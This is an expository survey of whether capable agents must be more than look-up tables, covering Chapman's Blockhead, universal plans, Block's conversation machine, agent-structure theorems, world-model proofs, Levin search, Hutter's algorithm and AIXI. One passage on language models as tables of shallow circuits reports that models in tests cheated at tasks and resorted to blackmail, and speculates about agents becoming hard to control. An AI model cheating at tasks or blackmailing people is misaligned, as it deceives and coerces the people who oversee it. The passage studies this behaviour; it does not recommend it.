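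Blockhead has a visual system with five markers, each pointing to one place in the image, and a central circuit of 152 gates that moves them. To add a block to the copy, the circuit puts one marker on a block with the right letter and another on the top block of the same stack. If the markers are in different places, it moves the top block to the table and checks again. Once they are in the same place, the wanted block is free and the circuit adds it to the copy. The circuit doesn't distinguish between different piles of unwanted blocks, so it handles most of the 10^56 arrangements in the same way.

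The 152 gates don't include the visual system, which Chapman simplified by letting it read the program's own record of the blocks. A realistic visual system should not bring back the exponential growth, because finding a block by its letter or following a pile upward takes work that grows slowly with the number of blocks. Blockhead's markers give it a memory, whereas a universal plan in Ginsberg's sense depends only on current sensor readings. Blockhead shows that a policy can be small even when the number of situations is astronomical, but not that most policies people want are like this, and Chapman himself called both the program and its problem trivial. Ginsberg's example of chess may be harder, because moving one piece one square can completely change the best move.

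Schoppers (1989) defended universal plans in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*. These plans store a robot's reactions to whole classes of situations, which takes up memory but shortens its average response time. In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) compared the size of these plans with the number of states they cover. With N blocks there are about N^N states, but the plans grow only in proportion to N³. For nine blocks, N^N is about 387 million and N³ is 729. Schoppers attributed the difference to variables. A rule such as "if something is on top of x and you need x, move that thing to the table" works for every block x, so the plan doesn't need a separate rule for each.

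In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), Ginsberg distinguished plans that give an action in every situation from caches, which give one only in some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. He had already accepted in his first article that preparing for all reasonably likely situations is practical. He objected to an agent that could only act on such preparation, because what its designers had foreseen would permanently limit its abilities.

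### Small and fast at the same time

The dispute was about how large universal plans tend to be, and neither side had proved much about planning problems in particular. In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) studied problems in which a state is a list of true or false facts, and each action has conditions and effects. They proved that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, not all of these problems can have a universal plan that needs only polynomial memory, chooses each action in polynomial time, and eventually reaches the goal from every state where this is possible.

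The polynomial hierarchy is a series of complexity classes that begins with P and NP. Problems at higher levels are stated with more alternations between "there is" and "for every", like a game with more moves. The hierarchy collapses if all levels above a certain point are the same, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

Universal plans are easy to construct if we drop the limit on either memory or time. Without the memory limit, the agent can use a table arranged as a decision tree. It checks one fact at each branch and reaches the right entry after as many checks as there are facts. Without the time limit, a small program can search for a shortest plan in each state and carry out that plan's first action. The plan has to be a shortest one because an agent that replans after every action might otherwise keep doing and undoing the same thing.

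These constructions are the two options in premise 4. The theorem also covers any combination of them, so it supports a version of the premise in which no method uses both little memory and little time. However, it assumes that the hierarchy doesn't collapse, and it doesn't rule out memory or time requirements between polynomial and exponential. It applies to planning problems with short descriptions, so it doesn't depend on premise 3's assumption that the agent has no structure to exploit.

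The proof uses n switches and a list of conditions, each of which names three switch positions and requires at least one of them. Deciding whether any setting meets all the conditions is NP-hard. In the planning version, the agent sets the switches, ticks the conditions it has met, and reaches the goal when every possible condition is ticked. Conditions that aren't on the list are ticked from the start, so a single universal plan has to handle every list for n switches. No solution takes more than 8n³ + 2n steps. If the plan were small and fast, running it would solve this NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

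A small, fast universal plan would not prove that P equals NP, because preparing it might have taken an enormous amount of work. But Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1982 that the polynomial hierarchy would still collapse if NP-hard problems became easy with polynomially many bits of prepared help, the same for all problems of a given size. So even unlimited computing beforehand would probably not produce such a plan for every planning problem.

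The switch problem also shows that short individual plans don't guarantee a small universal plan, since every list that has a solution has a short one. A universal plan represents a whole set of plans, one for each state from which the agent can reach the goal. In *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations*, Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson compare it with a macro plan, which names sequences of actions and reuses them. If each macro runs the previous one twice, 40 macros can describe a trillion actions. They show that neither form can always replace the other without a large increase in size, so a problem may have structure that only one form can use.

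The size of a policy can also depend on how good it has to be. Jonsson and Backstrom, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, discuss a 1994 result by Bart Selman about stacking blocks. For some goals, no small and fast universal plan always uses the fewest moves, unless small circuits can solve every problem in NP, which is unlikely. Schoppers's plans and Chapman's program avoid this limit because they only have to build the right stack, which a small policy can do.

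Jonsson and colleagues also studied problems in which the agent can undo any action with one more. Such an agent can wander at random between neighbouring states until it finds the goal. Choosing each step takes little time or memory, and the agent can make the chance of missing a reachable goal as small as it likes by walking for longer. But the walk can take exponentially many steps, so much of the work moves from computing to acting. Some reversible problems have no short solution anyway. Moving 64 discs in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, for example, takes at least 2^64 − 1 moves. When Jonsson and colleagues compared a random planner with Graphplan, an existing planning program, neither was consistently faster.

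### Would a table be intelligent?

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used a look-up table to argue that behaviour alone cannot make a system intelligent. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Whenever a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints its next line. Its answers would be as sensible as a person's, but Block thought the machine had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that the intelligence belonged to the people who composed the conversations. Philosophers later nicknamed the machine "Blockhead", though it is unrelated to Chapman's program of the same name.

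If the judge types 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 30, there are about 10^1,477 possible inputs, so the machine would be far too large to build. Block replied that he needed it to be logically possible, not feasible. That is a fair reply if the question is what the word "intelligence" means, but it is less helpful if the question is what kinds of system could actually behave intelligently.

Hector Levesque, an AI researcher, made this point in 2009 with addition. Suppose someone who can't add sits in a room and uses a book to find the sum of any twenty ten-digit numbers. A book that lists every answer needs (10^10)^20 = 10^200 entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A book that fits in the room has to contain a method instead, such as adding the columns and carrying. But a person who has memorised that method and follows it correctly has learned to add. Levesque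 was answering John Searle's similar story about a person who uses a rule book to answer questions in Chinese without understanding the language.

Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist, argued in 2007 that physical limits on storage rule out Block's machine as a realistic explanation of good conversation. By one common estimate, the observable universe can hold about 10^120 bits. If each character the judge types adds about one bit of information, a table of that size could cover only about 400 characters of the judge's typing. Shieber accepted that passing the test does not logically prove intelligence, but he thought it could be very strong evidence.

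Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, pointed out in 2011 that a computer could trivially pass any conversation test of fixed length "in principle", because a look-up table could pass it. People who deny that machines can think should therefore make their claim about programs of reasonable size and speed. He suggested stating such claims in terms of the difference between polynomial and exponential growth. However, this difference only appears as conversations get longer. For a test of fixed length, the table has a definite size, and someone still has to decide whether that size is too large.

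The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2014) was less willing to assume that the table has no mind. If a program simulated a human mind well enough to hold a conversation, a programmer could speed it up by computing some of its answers in advance, and could repeat this until only a table was left. Each change would preserve the program's answers and move some work from the conversation to the preparation. McDermott concluded that anyone who credits the original program with mental states cannot simply dismiss the table. A defender of Block could answer that the table only replays thinking that took place during its preparation.

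### Who fills the table?

At a billion entries per second, filling in the table for the one-minute histories would take over 36 years. Chess programmers have filled in complete tables for endgames with few pieces, but they knew the rules and could compute every result. Someone who doesn't know the environment can't work out what the entries should be, however fast their computer is.

If a short program produces the entries, the agent could run that program instead, and the table's only advantage is a faster response.

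Even a very small table can be hard to fill. Laurence and colleagues studied agents whose action depends only on the current state, so their tables have one entry per state. In one of their examples, the agent in effect sets n switches one by one and succeeds if the combination lights a lamp. The table has only n one-bit entries for the switches, but finding the right ones is the NP-hard switches-and-lamp problem from the first section. If the environment can also respond to the same action in different ways, deciding whether a successful table exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, meaning it is one of the hardest problems at that level.

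An agent can avoid filling the whole table by storing answers only for the situations it meets. This saves a lot of work when situations recur, but the agent still needs another way to find the answer in each new situation.

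## Whether good performance can rule out a look-up table

A look-up table can make the same choices as an agent that works out its answers, so an observer who sees only the choices may be unable to tell the two apart. Premise 4 allows an agent only stored answers and exhaustive search, so it matters whether good performance can ever show that an agent is doing something else.

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, asked a broader version of this question, which was whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Behaviour is agent-like, roughly, if it reliably steers events towards particular outcomes. Garrabrant suggested one possible definition of the architecture: a model of the world, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will achieve the goal. The online introduction *Agent structure problem* calls the proposed implication a "pre-formal conjecture",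 and its main terms still lack exact definitions.

A giant look-up table can behave like an agent without modelling or searching for anything, which makes it an apparent counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture. Garrabrant replied that perhaps nobody can produce such a table without an agent-like search, much as Block's conversation machine depended on the people who composed its lines. His longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in the program's history, or in the process that brought the program to our attention. The third option covers short programs that print every possible table, because somebody still has to find the one that behaves brilliantly among the others.

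In 2024, Alex Altair, who also works on the theory of agents, tried to make the question more precise. In his version, we run every policy in every environment of some class and keep the policies that score well. He hoped to show that those policies have a high degree of agent structure, meaning something like a world model, a way of planning and a representation of what the agent values. The environments have to be varied, because simple rules are enough to score well in a narrow class. For example, an agent can get out of any maze without loops by keeping to the left-hand wall.

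A high score over a finite time doesn't rule out a look-up table, so Altair suggested two further conditions that might. One limits the program's length, and the other requires the program to keep performing well as the class of environments grows.

### Short programs

Suppose a black box correctly outputs whether 20-bit inputs contain an odd number of 1s. After 1,000 correct answers, it could still be a table with 1,000 rows, and further tests only raise the minimum size of the table.

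In 2025 Alfred Harwood, a fellow in an Altair programme, worked out how short a table can be. That minimum is useful if we know the length of the program in the box. He counts a program as a table if it stores a separate representation of every input and output and searches them for the answer. The program may compress its entries by giving short codes to the common ones.

Let the table have m cells, half for inputs and half for outputs. If entry i appears n_i times and its code is l_i bits long, the table takes up

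L = Σ n_i l_i

bits. The codes can't all be short. For the program to tell where one code ends and the next begins, the lengths must satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality,

Σ 2^(−l_i) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over the different entries. A one-bit code uses up half of this allowance and a two-bit code a quarter. L is smallest when each entry's share of the allowance equals its share of the cells, so that 2^(−l_i) = n_i/m and l_i = log₂(m/n_i). Writing p_i for n_i/m, this gives

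L_min = Σ n_i log₂(m/n_i) = m Σ p_i log₂(1/p_i).

The last sum is the entropy of the entries, the average number of bits needed to specify the contents of a randomly chosen cell. A table therefore needs at least m times this many bits, plus the instructions for decoding and searching it.

For example, a table with four inputs and four outputs has eight cells. If all eight entries differ, each needs three bits, so the table needs 24. If the four outputs are the same, the repeated entry fills half the cells and needs only one bit each time. The inputs still need three bits each, so the total falls to 16.

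Harwood's example is a box that adds a thousand zeros to the end of any input. Suppose the program inside is a million bits long and answers 31,500 different inputs correctly, none of which already ends in a thousand zeros. A table would need 63,000 different entries for the inputs and outputs, at just under 16 bits each. That is slightly more than a million bits, so the program is not a table. It may still be computing a function other than the intended one that gives the same answers to all 31,500 inputs.

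The bound depends on the table storing its inputs as well as its outputs. For the complete odd-number table with 20-bit inputs, it gives a minimum of about 24 million bits. But a program that stored only the answers, in the order of the inputs, would need 1,048,576 bits, and most people would call that a table too. One of Harwood's readers raised a similar case, in which a program calculates from the input which row to read. Harwood agreed that excluding tables from every part of a program requires counting distinct outputs. A yes-or-no rule has only two, so the test would then exclude almost nothing.

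Most real programs also mix tables with computation. To square the last digit of a number, a program can find the digit and then look up its square in a table with ten rows. This program handles infinitely many inputs. Harwood doesn't count it as a table, because finding the last digit captures something important about the function. Another reader replied that calculating a function is, for most purposes, a very good way of compressing its table, and that the algorithm a program uses matters more than whether we call it a table. Harwood keeps the distinction because two AI systems could behave identically in training, one by calculating and one by looking up answers, and then behave differently on new inputs.

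An exhaustive search program, which tries each possible answer in turn and checks it, also passes the length test, because it is short even if it runs slowly. If a short program gives good answers, we can therefore rule out one of the two options in premise 4, storing everything, but not exhaustive search.

### Growing environments

Altair's other condition led to a theorem by fellows at Dovetail Research, the group where he works. They consider a series of finite environments, each of which contains the previous one and adds new states. No action leads from the old states to the new ones. Each environment has a finite set of goals, and a policy's performance is its probability of success, summed over every pair of goal and starting state. One policy is more robust than another if its performance grows faster as the environments get larger.

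A finite table has to take some default action d for every input that it doesn't list. Suppose its entries cover k combinations of goal and starting state. In any other combination, the agent never meets an input from the table, because the goal and starting state are part of every input. It therefore always takes action d. Each combination adds at most 1 to the score, so

performance of the table ≤ k + performance of always taking d.

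Because k stays fixed as the environment gets larger, the table's performance eventually grows no faster than that of an agent that always does the same thing.

Suppose the environment consists of separate numbered rooms. Each room shows its number in binary, one digit at a time, and the door opens if the agent repeats every digit. An agent that always answers 1 escapes from only 19 of the first million rooms, those whose numbers are all 1s. A table that covers a thousand rooms and otherwise answers 1 escapes from at most 1,019 of the million. An agent that repeats the last digit it saw escapes from all million.

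To analyze how the better policies work, the fellows assume that every policy is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It reads its input one symbol at a time, updates its state after each symbol, and takes the action assigned to its final state. A policy that is more robust than every default action can't be a table, so there must be at least two actions that it takes on infinitely many inputs each. Some of those inputs have more symbols than the machine has states, so the machine must revisit a state while reading them. The automaton therefore contains at least two cycles that classify inputs, meaning that it can repeat them any number of times and still end at the same action. These can be two separate loops, or one loop that passes through states with different actions.

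This is very little structure. The agent that repeats digits has this much, with one state for "the last digit was 0" and another for "the last digit was 1". So does a machine that alternates between two actions whatever it observes. Neither has a world model or a plan. The fellows present their theorem only as a starting point. They report a similar result for automata with a simple form of unlimited memory, but haven't extended it to general computer programs.

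The theorem is also hard to apply to an actual agent. Only unlimited growth in performance can rule out a table, and an observer who has tested an agent in finitely many environments can't be sure that its performance will keep growing. Harwood's bound works with finitely many tests, but only because the observer also knows the program's length.

### World models in capable agents

Stronger conclusions are possible about agents that can achieve many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that such an agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct an approximate model of its environment. They contrast this with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representation of it.

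In this setting, the environment has finitely many states, the agent always sees which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. Taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability P. A world model is an estimate of all these probabilities. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the length of the longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. This is a worst-case condition over goals, because falling short on a single goal violates it.

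The proof extracts the model by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot that pulls at a stiff drawer opens it 70% of the time. We give the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can press the left button and then open the drawer at most k times in 100 attempts, or press the right button and then open it more than k times. A competent robot presses right if k is 50 and left if k is 90. The value at which it switches is close to 70, so we can estimate the drawer's probability from the robot's first moves alone. Richens and colleagues proved that the error of the estimate P̂ satisfies

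|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.7, δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals of depth 101, the estimate is within 0.07 of the true value. At depth 10,001, it is within 0.007. In experiments, Richens and colleagues also recovered accurate models from agents that clearly violated the worst-case condition.

The result holds only for goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal for immediate outcomes even if its policy places no useful limits on the probabilities. Such an agent has to know which action is more likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

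None of this rules out a look-up table. The theorem applies to a policy however it is implemented, so a table that makes the same choices contains the same information. The proof uses only about n goals for each transition. With 10 states, 4 actions and n = 100, that is about 40,000 goals, and a table could easily store which button to press for each. The world model here is itself a table of 400 probabilities. The theorem excludes only tables whose entries carry no information about the environment.

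A table for *all* the goals would be much larger. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, notes that the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially (n appears in the exponent of an exponent). Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents whose choices can be random and to environments they can only partly observe. The condition is still worst-case, but it covers a smaller set of goals, whose number grows only exponentially.

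An agent with a single objective needs to know less about its environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider a policy that depends only on the current state and is exactly optimal for one reward function. They assume we consider all possible transition probabilities equally likely before we see the policy. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4^10 policies, or about a million. Each is optimal in an equal share of environments, because swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities to about a millionth of the environments, or 20 bits of information. In general, the number of bits is the number of states times log₂ of the number of actions.

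This is also the exact length of the policy's look-up table, which here has ten entries of two bits each. Under these assumptions, every bit in the table is information about the environment. That information is far from a complete model of the environment, which would consist of 360 independent probabilities. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form in which an agent holds the information, and their result doesn't yet cover policies that are good but not optimal. The equal weighting describes an observer's uncertainty about the environment, and the agent must still be optimal in the environment it faces.

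*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only good average performance, so an agent may fail badly at some bets if it does well enough at the rest. Suppose one side of a bet wins with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. An agent that picks the worse side with probability w wins with probability 0.9 − 0.8w. To stay within 5% of the best possible value, w can be no more than about 0.056. But when the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, an agent that always picks the worse side falls only about 4% short, so its choices needn't reveal much. The reconstructed model's error, averaged over bets on all transitions, shrinks as the agent's average shortfall decreases and the number of attempts in each bet increases.

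Nayebi also proved that agents need memory if they can't observe everything relevant. For example, two histories might end with the same view of a closed drawer, but in one somebody has just put a key inside, and in the other somebody has just taken it out. An agent whose memory is the same after both histories has to bet the same way on finding the key, so it does badly after at least one of them. The more often such pairs come up, the larger its average shortfall must be. The result rules out a table with one entry per current observation, but a table with one entry per history would still work.

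The average-case results depend on which bets the average includes. If the same side nearly always wins, an agent can score well by always choosing it, without knowing anything else about the environment. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must track differences that its goals never test.

### Language models as tables of circuits

People have long disagreed about whether large language models are look-up tables. These models learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. They are too small to be literal look-up tables with a row for every prompt. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters contains 1.6 × 10^13 bits, which by Harwood's formula is enough for at most about 400 billion rows. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion prompts of just three tokens, and models respond to much longer ones. Even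 a table that left out the prompts and stored a single 16-bit token as each answer would have room for only a trillion answers.

People who compare language models to look-up tables usually mean it more loosely. In 2023, *Against LLM Reductionism* objected that the comparison suggests models merely memorise and can't handle data unlike their training data, despite evidence that they can learn general algorithms and use representations of the world. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) defends a version that concerns only behaviour. On this theory, a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. Compared with humans, models should therefore struggle more with rare tasks than with difficult ones. A test case is "chmess", which is chess with slightly altered rules. However, if two tasks count as "sufficiently similar" because the same method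 solves both, a model that had learned a general algorithm would also fit the theory.

*LLMs as Giant Lookup Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a post from March 2026, proposes that a language model is a vast collection of small circuits, from which it selects and combines the ones that suit the task. The entries in this table are procedures, so they can handle inputs that weren't in the training data. They are shallow because the network's fixed number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can perform before producing a token. The circuits share neurons, so their number can grow faster than the width of the network.

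The post offers this as an answer to a puzzle. In 2019 its author would have expected systems as capable as those of early 2026 to pursue their goals ruthlessly and be almost impossible to control, but the models didn't seem to be like that. When they failed at a problem, they tended to try one strategy after another and made less use of the details of earlier failures to develop a complicated new one. When they cheated at tasks or resorted to blackmail in tests, they seemed to act opportunistically, with little attempt to hide their actions afterwards or fit them into a larger plan.

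These observations fit the theory, but they are informal impressions of models from one period, and an agent that plans badly could behave the same way. The post also includes the possibility that models are only now turning into full agents, and that the expected problems will appear by the end of 2026 or within the following five years.

It also draws the hopeful conclusion that if a model contains a large but finite number of circuits, developers could in principle make it safer by checking nearly all of them in training and removing the harmful ones. The author's "extremely speculative" guess is that a trillion-parameter model contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits. One reader objected that it is unclear what it would mean for a circuit that adds numbers or recalls a fact to be safe or unsafe. Another pointed out that shallow circuits can together carry out almost any program, as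 logic gates do, so checking them one by one might guarantee good behaviour only in situations like those in training.

Much of the discussion was about how circuits pass information to one another. The author thought that general-purpose search would be difficult if each step had to fit its results into a single token, which carries only about ten bits. David Mannheim replied that people also have limited short-term memory and still reason. Others noted that a model's later layers can also read internal results from earlier layers at previous positions in the text. This gives the model far more than ten bits to work with, though the number of layers still limits how long a chain of these results can be.

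Readers also questioned the contrast with humans, because people often act on familiar patterns without searching through alternatives. Some suspected that human thought also comes from crude mechanisms that produce impressive results only when combined. The author accepted that language models can carry out much longer computations when they write out their reasoning before answering, but hadn't worked out how far this undermines the theory.

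The post suggests that most of the optimisation may happen during training, and that the finished model mainly reuses the results. If so, language models would fit Garrabrant's longer conjecture, since the search that explains their behaviour would be in their history.

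## Brute-force search as a universal optimal method

A brute-force search for the right setting of n switches takes up to 2^n tests. The search can instead try all *programs* that might find the right setting. The computation needed then depends mainly on the length of the best program, which can stay the same however many switches there are. Theorists have used this idea to define methods that are provably optimal, in one sense or another, over very wide ranges of problems.

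### Levin search

Leonid Levin published the earliest of these methods in 1973, for problems whose answers are easy to check. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes such problems in general form using a function g that is quick to compute. Given x, the task is to find some y such that g(y) = x. In the switches-and-lamp problem, y is a setting of the switches, g uses the circuit diagram to compute the lamp's state from that setting, and x is the desired result, "the lamp is on".

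Levin search has three steps.

1. Run every possible program on x in parallel, and give each program p a share 2^(−l(p)) of the computing time, where l(p) is its length in bits.
2. Whenever a program prints an answer y, compute g(y).
3. Stop as soon as g(y) = x.

A computer can't start infinitely many programs at once, but it can alternate between them. In a schedule that Hutter credits to Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, the programs take steps in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4 and so on. Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 every fourth, and program k one step in 2^k. This version allots steps by a program's place in the list instead of its length, but in both versions a program that runs forever can't stop the others from running.

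If a program p finds a correct answer, the whole search takes at most

2^(l(p)) × (running time of p + time to check its answer),

because p gets a share 2^(−l(p)) of the time. This holds for every program that solves the problem, including the best one, and nobody has to know which one that is.

For a fixed program, the factor 2^(l(p)) doesn't depend on n. So if any program takes polynomial time to find settings that light the lamp, Levin search does too. Therefore, if P equals NP, we already have a polynomial-time method for finding such settings whenever they exist. If none exist, Levin search never stops.

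### A 100-bit program

If the best program for some problem is 100 bits long, about as much information as twelve typed characters, the factor is 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30. For a program that runs in one second, the bound on Levin search's running time is about 4 × 10^22 years, roughly three trillion times the age of the universe. Most useful programs are far longer, and each extra bit doubles the factor.

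If the 100-bit program takes n³ steps, the bound beats trying all the settings from 121 switches on, where 2^100 × n³ is smaller than 2^n. With fewer switches, the guarantee is worse than that of the simplest brute-force search. At 121 switches and a billion steps per second, both methods would need about 8 × 10^19 years.

Being optimal up to a constant factor doesn't guarantee that a method is fast on problems of realistic size. Hutter warns that big-O notation hides this, since even 10^42 counts as a constant. He also points out that researchers have successfully used versions of Levin search on some difficult machine learning problems, despite the large factor. The bound is an upper limit on the search time, and the search may finish much earlier if a shorter program happens to work.

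### Moving the factor out of the way

Hutter's algorithm starts from a formal specification of a problem, such as a slow program known to be correct, and searches for faster programs that provably give the same answers. It runs three processes in parallel.

- The first gets 10% of the time and goes through all possible proofs in a formal system. Whenever a proof shows that some program p is correct and never takes longer than a bound t_p, the process adds p and t_p to a list.
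- The second also gets 10%. It computes the bounds on the list for the current input x and keeps track of the program with the lowest one.
- The third gets 80%. It runs the program that currently has the lowest bound for 1 step, then restarts with a limit of 2, 4, 8 and so on, switching whenever a better program appears, until one finishes.

*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* describes the main change from Levin's method as a search through proofs instead of programs (2017). Each useful proof is about a particular program, however, so the algorithm still searches through programs indirectly. For every program p with a suitable proof, its running time is at most

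5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time to compute t_p(x)) + c_p,

where d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x. Since time bounds are often quick to compute, the first term usually dominates for large inputs, and there the algorithm is at most five times slower than the bound for the best program.

The algorithm also works where Levin search doesn't. For example, the fastest way Hutter knew to check the product of two n × n matrices took about as long as multiplying them, on the order of n^2.81 steps. Nobody knows whether an undiscovered algorithm needs only about n² log n. If one exists and has a suitable proof, Hutter's algorithm already multiplies large enough matrices at nearly that speed.

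The huge factor has moved into the constants. If the shortest proof for p is L bits long, c_p is of the order of 40 × 2^(L+1) × L². A proof about a 100-bit program has to include the program, its time bound and the reasons both are right, so 1,000 bits would be very short. Even then, c_p is about 10^309 steps. The algorithm has a better bound than Levin search only if the best program takes more than about 10^279 steps. A computer that handled many inputs could save its list of programs and do most of this work only once, but it would never finish that work.

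### Problems with no fastest program

All these guarantees compare a method with the best program, but some problems have no best program. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that for some problems, there is a much faster program than any given correct one. The difference can be exponential. On all but finitely many inputs, if the first program takes 2^s steps, the second takes at most s. There is a faster program than the second one too, and so on without end. Hutter adds that the programs in such a sequence get longer and that no algorithm can generate the sequence.

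Hutter's algorithm avoids a contradiction with Blum's theorem by ignoring programs without a proof of correctness. On one of Blum's problems, some other correct program must be exponentially faster than Hutter's algorithm. But on large inputs the algorithm is at most a constant factor slower than any provably correct program, so the formal system can't contain a proof that the faster program is correct.

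Blum's problems have no fastest procedure, tractable or not, so "the fastest method" is not always defined. He constructed them to show this, and we can learn little from them about the problems people want to solve.

### Measuring intelligence across all environments

Levin search and Hutter's algorithm need an exact description of the problem, whereas an agent in an unknown environment also has to learn what its problem is. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a measure of how well a policy π does at this across all computable environments. They define

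Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

The sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is again the length of the shortest program for μ, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

Under this measure, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low, because it does well in only one fairly complicated environment. *Universal Intelligence* ranks it below a simple agent that keeps a table of the average reward after each combination of observation and action. This agent usually picks the best action in its table and sometimes a random one, which lets it exploit some regularity in a great many environments. But it fails if the reward comes from alternating between "up" and "down", because its table doesn't include its own last action. An agent whose table covers the last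 two rounds succeeds. Covering more rounds helps further but requires a larger table.

The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces these four numbers and then gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the weights. However, some unequal weighting is unavoidable because there are infinitely many environments.

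An agent that does well on average can still meet with disaster in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who gives a player $10 each time the player says "yes", but who plans to shoot the player for saying "yes" in the thirteenth round. A player who isn't intelligent enough to notice the pattern may survive the round that kills one who has noticed it. Legg and Hutter still consider "yes" the intelligent answer, given what the player knows.

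The measure is impractical as a test because no algorithm can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that it is computable only in the limit. Testing an agent on a random sample of environment programs would give an estimate.

### AIXI

The policy with the highest possible value of Υ is AIXI, the idealised agent whose dependence on the choice of programming language came up earlier. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines its action in round k as

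a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{x_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{x_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · ξ(a_1x_1 … a_mx_m),

ξ(a_1x_1 … a_mx_m) = Σ_q 2^(−l(q)).

Here a_i is the action in round i, x_i is what the agent then receives, r_i is the reward contained in x_i, and m is the last round the agent plans for. The second sum runs over all environment programs q that respond to the actions a_1 … a_m with exactly x_1 … x_m.

The formula describes two exhaustive searches. One goes through all programs that could have produced the history so far. The other goes through all possible futures up to round m, taking the best action at each of the agent's moves and a weighted sum over the environment's responses. Even with only two actions and two possible responses per round, 20 rounds have about 1.1 trillion possible futures.

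Suppose only two programs fit the history. In the 10-bit program, the left door gives a reward of 1 and the right door gives 0. In the 12-bit program, the rewards are swapped. AIXI weights the programs by 2^(−10) and 2^(−12), a ratio of four to one, so it chooses the left door. If it gets no reward, the shorter program no longer fits, and AIXI chooses the right door next time.

AIXI is optimal only in its use of information. Hutter illustrates this with messages in a public-key code. Anyone who finds the two prime factors of a published number can decipher them. The rule for deciphering them is short, so AIXI could learn it from few observations. But all known methods of factoring a large number on an ordinary computer take far too long. In the terms used earlier, AIXI keeps query cost low and ignores computational cost.

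No computer can run AIXI. No algorithm can tell in every case whether a program that hasn't responded yet ever will, so none can determine all the weights. A computer can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action, but nobody can be sure when it has done so.

### AIXItl

A computer could try to match every agent of limited size and speed. One way is to keep AIXI's formula but allow only environment programs up to a certain length and running time. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains why this achieves little. In chess, the resulting agent would match a player that searches all continuations by brute force, but it would take enormously longer. A brute-force player with a reasonable amount of time is itself very weak.

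AIXItl searches through *policies* instead. It considers programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per round. In each round, a program must output an action and an estimate of the reward it will obtain. Before the first round, AIXItl goes through all strings of a fixed length L and keeps those that prove some program never overestimates its reward. Without this check, AIXItl would always choose the program with the most inflated estimate. AIXItl then repeats the following steps.

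1. Run all the remaining programs on the history, for at most t steps each.
2. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate.
3. Add the new observation and reward to the history.

There can be about 2^l programs, so each round takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. If l is 100 and each program may run for one second, a single action takes up to 4 × 10^22 years. The preparation usually takes much longer, on the order of L² × 2^L steps, because a proof about a program is longer than the program. The instructions for AIXItl are nevertheless very short, because beyond a fixed core they only have to specify the three limits.

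AIXItl is guaranteed to act on an estimate at least as high as any that a program within the limits can justify with a proof of the permitted length or less. The guarantee doesn't cover programs that act well but have no useful proof about their rewards. AIXItl also exceeds the time limit that it sets for its competitors, whereas bounded optimality requires the best program that a given machine can run. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter considered the stricter aim of an agent that takes only t steps and matches every other agent with the same limit. He thought such an agent would be ideal but might not exist.

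### What is left of the argument

Levin search is a short, explicit method that solves every problem with easily checkable answers within a constant factor of the best program's running time. This contradicts premise 5 as it stands. The time needed to try every program grows exponentially with the length of the best program, but not necessarily with the size of the problem. By the usual convention, even 2^100 × n³ steps count as tractable, because the number is polynomial in n.

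The argument therefore can show only that the known methods are impractical, not that no universal optimal method exists. Hutter thought that removing the factor 2^l from AIXItl without giving up its universality would almost certainly be very difficult, but this is his judgement rather than a proven result.

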